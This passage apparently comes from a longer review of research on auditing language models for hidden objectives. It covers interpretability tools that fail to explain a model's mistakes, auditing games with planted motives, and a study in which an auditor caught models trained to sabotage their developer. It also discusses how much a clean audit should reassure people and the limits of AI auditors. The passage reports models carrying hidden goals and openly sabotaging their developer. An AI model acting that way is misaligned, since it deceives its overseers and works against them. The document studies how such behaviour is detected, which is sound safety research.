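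An automated system found thousands of cases like this in real conversations. For each one, another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt and sampling new replies. The researchers turned the results into claims that a given edit would substantially change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less.

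A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. A good explanation of Gemma's mistake should help the predictor infer that renaming the inputs would prevent it.

None of the three tools improved the predictions. The researchers scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, every version of the tools they tried changed this figure by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, and all these changes could easily be due to chance. The results were broadly the same for a second model under study and with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

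The tools' output sometimes led the predictor to the right answer, but it misled the predictor or left out the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit. Usually the output mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, without connecting them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

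Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same tools do better in auditing games because a planted motive often shows up as something foreign to the conversation, such as a mention of reward models beside a recipe. An auditor can look for such oddities. The cause of Gemma's mistake was an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looked out of place.

They also question how much natural language autoencoders help researchers form hypotheses. For four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, they described the behaviour to older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the published cause was among the first three explanations in at least 60% of attempts. The test may be somewhat easy, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes. It still suggests that auditors in these cases needed more help choosing between explanations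 than thinking of them.

The negative result is also limited because someone could find the cause of every behaviour in the test by editing the prompt, without reading activations. A hidden motive that affects many conversations might be easier to detect from activations than a misleading variable name. Sheshadri and colleagues worry about the opposite possibility, that a motive that arises by accident might be spread more thinly through the model than one planted by brief, narrow training. Researchers can't settle this by planting more motives in the same way. They would need to test auditors on faults that developers discovered by other means and that the auditors hadn't heard of.

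### How much a clean audit should reassure people

Marks told VentureBeat that developers might one day give a model to people skilled at finding hidden goals, and that "if they fail to find one, that will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on how often those people find a hidden goal when a model has one.

Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and auditors never accuse a sound model. If they find 13% of hidden aims, as the single AI agent did in the auditing game, a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden aim only from 10% to 8.8%. If they find 42%, the chance falls to 6.1%. They would have to find about 90% to bring it to 1.1%. But these rates come from games with planted aims, and nobody knows the rate for aims that arise in ordinary training.

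Auditors can also report problems in sound models. The hidden-objective game and AuditBench don't measure how often this happens, because every model in them had something to find. The husky experiment has the same limitation, since it included no sound classifier. AuditBench also allowed ten guesses, so an auditor could succeed with nine wrong guesses and one right one.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include sound models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an AI auditor examined five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the others. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time. But even an auditor who wrongly accused 30% of sound models would clear both about half the time. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment. The researchers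 conclude only that their audits would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

### What outsiders can repeat

A member of the public who hears that a model passed an audit has to trust the people who carried it out, unless someone independent can repeat the work. Outsiders can repeat a good deal of the research on methods:

- Sheshadri and colleagues released the AuditBench models, their training data and the auditing agent.
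- The open copy of the hidden-objective model is available with its documents.
- Karvonen and colleagues published their cases and code, and tested a natural language autoencoder for Gemma that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released.

Training a new autoencoder is possible but takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, which is small compared with the leading commercial models, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

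Repeating an audit of a commercial model is much harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed Anthropic's training data to confirm why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in the wrong language. Outsiders have neither that data nor the model's activations, which puts them in roughly the same position as the team that lost the auditing game. AuditBench suggests they could still find some faults by prompting, especially if the developer let them control the chat format.

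Most of the work in this section also comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, including the negative result from Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom helped develop natural language autoencoders. Their willingness to publish it is some reason to believe the favourable results too. But Anthropic still decides which of its audits to publish and in how much detail.

Even an excellent audit calibrates public trust only if people respond to its quality. To apply Jacovi and Miller's test, researchers could give people audit reports from a team that finds 90% of planted faults and from one that finds 10%, and see whether a clean report from the better team raises their trust more. None of these auditing studies tested the public this way. In the skin-lesion study, people who learned of a weakness trusted the system more than people who saw no examples, so a frank list of faults might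 reassure readers who ought to worry.

### When an AI reads the representation for people

Delegating to an AI makes audits cheaper and easier to repeat, but it puts more models between the representation and the public. In the audit with natural language autoencoders, one model described the activations, a second read the descriptions and wrote a report, and a third decided whether the report was right. All were versions of Claude. Outside an auditing game, there is no known correct answer to compare the report with, so a person has to judge it without knowing whether the first model invented a detail or the second misunderstood the description.

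Running more auditors doesn't remove this problem. If ten independent auditors each succeed 13% of the time, at least one of them will succeed about 75% of the time. On average, though, about nine of the ten reports would miss the fault, and someone would have to recognise the one that found it. The 75% figure is also an overestimate, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that its agents often fixated on early ideas.

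AI auditors can't read everything either. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every position in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so someone has to choose which parts to read. Activations may matter more to auditors if written reasoning becomes less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

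Asking a model to explain itself may not remove the need for an outside auditor. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. The models predicted each other's behaviour as accurately as their own, so the researchers found no sign that a model could draw on private knowledge of its internal state.

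People can check an AI auditor's report most easily when it ends in a test of behaviour. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent saw signs in a model's features that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Anyone with access to the model could ask the same questions, without understanding the features or trusting the agent that read them. When an auditor finds nothing, outsiders have no such questions to repeat, so they have to judge the report by how often the auditor has found known faults.
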